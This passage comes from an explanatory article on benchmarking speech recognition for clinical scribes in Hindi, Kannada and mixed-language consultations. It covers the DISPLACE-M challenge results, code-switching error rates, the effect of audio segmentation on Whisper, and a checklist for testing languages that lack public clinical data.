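The first two rows are in the same language, but the WER triples from the first to the second. It then nearly quadruples from the acted German consultations to the real English interviews, even though Whisper generally handles English well. Accents, illness, phone recordings, ward noise and differences in scoring could all contribute to that increase. At the Indian hospital, Whisper's WER is 25 points higher in Hindi than in English and 52 points higher in Kannada. For Gemini, the differences are only 4 and 21 points.

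For Hindi, the recording conditions and the use of real patients probably explain more of the difference than language does, at least with a good system. For Kannada, the language itself adds many errors, even with Gemini. A German hospital will probably see an error rate above 3% on its own wards.

### Community health visits in Hindi

*Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (Dhanya E, Meena and colleagues, 2026) describes the DISPLACE-M challenge, a competition that tests speech systems on real conversations between Indian community health workers and the people they advise. Eighty health workers in the states of Haryana and Bihar recorded about 55 hours in homes, schools, health centres and village meeting places, using a phone at a distance from the speakers. The conversations are mainly in Hindi, with English words and regional languages such as Bhojpuri mixed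 in.

| System | Trained on the challenge's recordings? | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | Yes | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| IndicConformer | Yes | 19.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 19.6% | 10.8% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Yes | 23.6% | 14.1% |
| Sarvam Saaras v3 | No | 24.6% | 14.2% |
| IndicConformer | No | 25.6% | 15.0% |

Gemini's WER is close to the 18.5% it had on the Hindi psychiatric interviews, which makes both results more believable. People produced the reference transcripts by correcting drafts from ASR models the organizers had adapted, so the scores may favour similar systems.

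The winners explain their method in *DASHA* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026). They started with Qwen3-ASR and scored it with a version of cpWER that also requires each word to occur at about the right time. Training on 1,800 hours of public Hindi speech lowered this error rate from 27.7% to 26.0%. Training on about 21 hours of challenge data then lowered it by another 6.1 points. A vendor that wants to serve a new group of patients may therefore gain more from a few dozen hours of their real consultations than from a much larger collection of general speech.

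### Switching languages in the middle of a sentence

Code-switching means moving between two languages within a conversation or a sentence. Someone speaking Hindi may use the English word for a test or a symptom because everyone at the clinic does. Switched words are often a small share of the total, so the overall WER barely reflects them. A tester can score them separately:

code-switched error rate = errors on switched words / switched words in the reference transcript

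Baroudi and colleagues found that under 5% of the words in the DISPLACE-M development recordings were English. IndicConformer had an error rate of 28.2% on the English words and 25.5% on all words. Qwen3-ASR, after training on public Hindi speech, had error rates of 29.1% on the English words and 26.0% on all words. The team suggests that training on one language can hurt recognition of words from another, because the model replaces them with similar-sounding Hindi words. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training because it uses two different models.

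The loss of accuracy can be much larger. In *MUSCAT* (Sinhamahapatra, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a set of conversations about scientific papers, Whisper had a WER of 12% on German speech but got 39% of the English words within it wrong. These English words were mostly technical terms, whereas many of those in the Hindi recordings, such as "madam", are part of everyday speech.

A test of mixed-language medical speech needs enough switched words to measure accuracy on them. *ViMedCSS* (2026), a collection of Vietnamese medical speech, includes at least one English medical term in every utterance and scores those terms separately. This works well for drug names, but it is less useful for estimating how often such errors would occur in an ordinary consultation.

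### When two people speak different languages

In an interpreted visit, the clinician speaks one language, the patient speaks another, and the interpreter speaks both. An ASR system has to recognize each change of language as well as the words. The leaderboard's Spanish score doesn't measure this, because nobody in the Spanish recordings switches to English.

*MUSCAT* tests part of the problem, although its conversations aren't medical and have no interpreter. In each of its six recordings, one person speaks English and the other answers in German, Turkish, Chinese or Vietnamese. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues divided the audio into pieces in three ways before giving it to Whisper:

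| Languages | Cut by people at each change of language | Cut by software that tracks speakers | Cut by software at pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and German | 10.9% | 20.6% | 23.9% |
| English and Turkish | 19.9% | 32.5% | 57.4% |
| English and Chinese | 8.2% | 12.9% | 19.3% |
| English and Vietnamese | 12.9% | 24.1% | 31.2% |

The words and voices are the same in every column, so the increases come from where the audio was cut. When a piece contained both languages, Whisper often translated one into the other or left a passage out. For example, it transcribed "Okay, I have another question" as the German "Okay, ich habe noch eine Frage". The set is only about 65 minutes long, and the reference transcripts began as Whisper drafts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

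If a system translates a patient's Spanish answer into English instead of transcribing it, the clinician sees a fluent sentence and may not realize that software translated it. If the system drops the Spanish and keeps only the interpreter's English, nobody can use the transcript to check the interpretation. A clinic that works with interpreters should test whether the product keeps both the patient's words and the interpretation, and whether it correctly labels the clinician, patient and interpreter.

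### The argument for shared Indian recordings

*Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (September 2026) argues that hospitals there can't compare products without a shared set of real consultations. Its survey of 13 datasets found only one with real clinical conversations from India, the psychiatric interviews, and those aren't public. The survey doesn't list DISPLACE-M, which has real recordings available to challenge participants under a data agreement. However, those recordings are mainly in one language and feature community health workers.

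The researchers also interviewed staff at four organizations that build or deploy scribes in India. Each had its own data and measured quality differently. One counted errors on important keywords, another tracked mainly cost and time, and others relied on clinicians' ratings and corrections. A hospital could not use the four sets of results to rank the products.

Translating English test sets wouldn't fill the gap, because consultations differ in more than language. According to studies cited in the paper, consultations in Indian government hospitals last about two minutes on average, and relatives often answer for the patient. The paper compared two simulated English datasets with a simulated Hindi one. Clinicians spoke about twice as many words as patients in the English conversations but slightly fewer than patients in the Hindi ones. Interruptions occurred in 12% of the Hindi turns and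 almost never in English. These figures come from an LLM's ratings of simulated conversations, so they are weak evidence about real clinics, but they show that a translated American script would be an unusual test for Indian consultations.

The paper proposes that a group of institutions contribute recordings under common rules and release only controlled parts of them. Limiting the release would protect patients and make it harder for developers to fit their models to the test. The main obstacles are consent, ownership and anonymization, which the proposal doesn't yet solve.

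### Testing a language that has no public clinical data

A clinic can follow the same steps as for an English test set, with some additions:

1. Ask the vendor for the WER and CER in that language. "Supports 99 languages" is not an accuracy figure.
2. If the consultations are acted, have native speakers improvise them instead of translating an English script.
3. Be careful with ready-made transcripts. Saha, Naznin and colleagues (2026), in *DocTalkBN*, collected 557 hours of televised medical advice in Bengali, but the text comes from YouTube's automatic subtitles, and people revised only 36 of the transcriptions. Scoring a system against that text would partly measure how closely it agrees with YouTube.
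4. Before transcription starts, decide how to write English terms, numbers, dialect words and compounds. Where two spellings are correct, list both and accept either.
5. Normalize 50 lines and have a native speaker compare them with the originals. This takes a few minutes and would expose missing vowels immediately.
6. Score switched words separately, along with drug names, doses and negation. Negation may not be a separate word. In Turkish, "ağrıyor" means "it hurts" and "ağrımıyor" means "it doesn't hurt", so a search for a word like "not" would miss the error.
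7. To compare languages, count details instead of words. Bilingual clinicians can act out equivalent consultations in both languages under the same conditions, and a reviewer can check how many of the medicines, doses and answers are correct in each transcript. With 200 details and 90% of them correct, the margin of error is at least 4 points.
8. Include interpreters, relatives and changes of language if they are part of the clinic's normal work, and report those consultations separately.

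The clinic also needs someone who can check the product's output after the test. If the clinician doesn't speak the patient's language and the scribe produces only an English note, the clinician can compare the note with what the interpreter said but not with what the patient said. For those visits, a bilingual staff member should regularly check a sample of notes against the audio.
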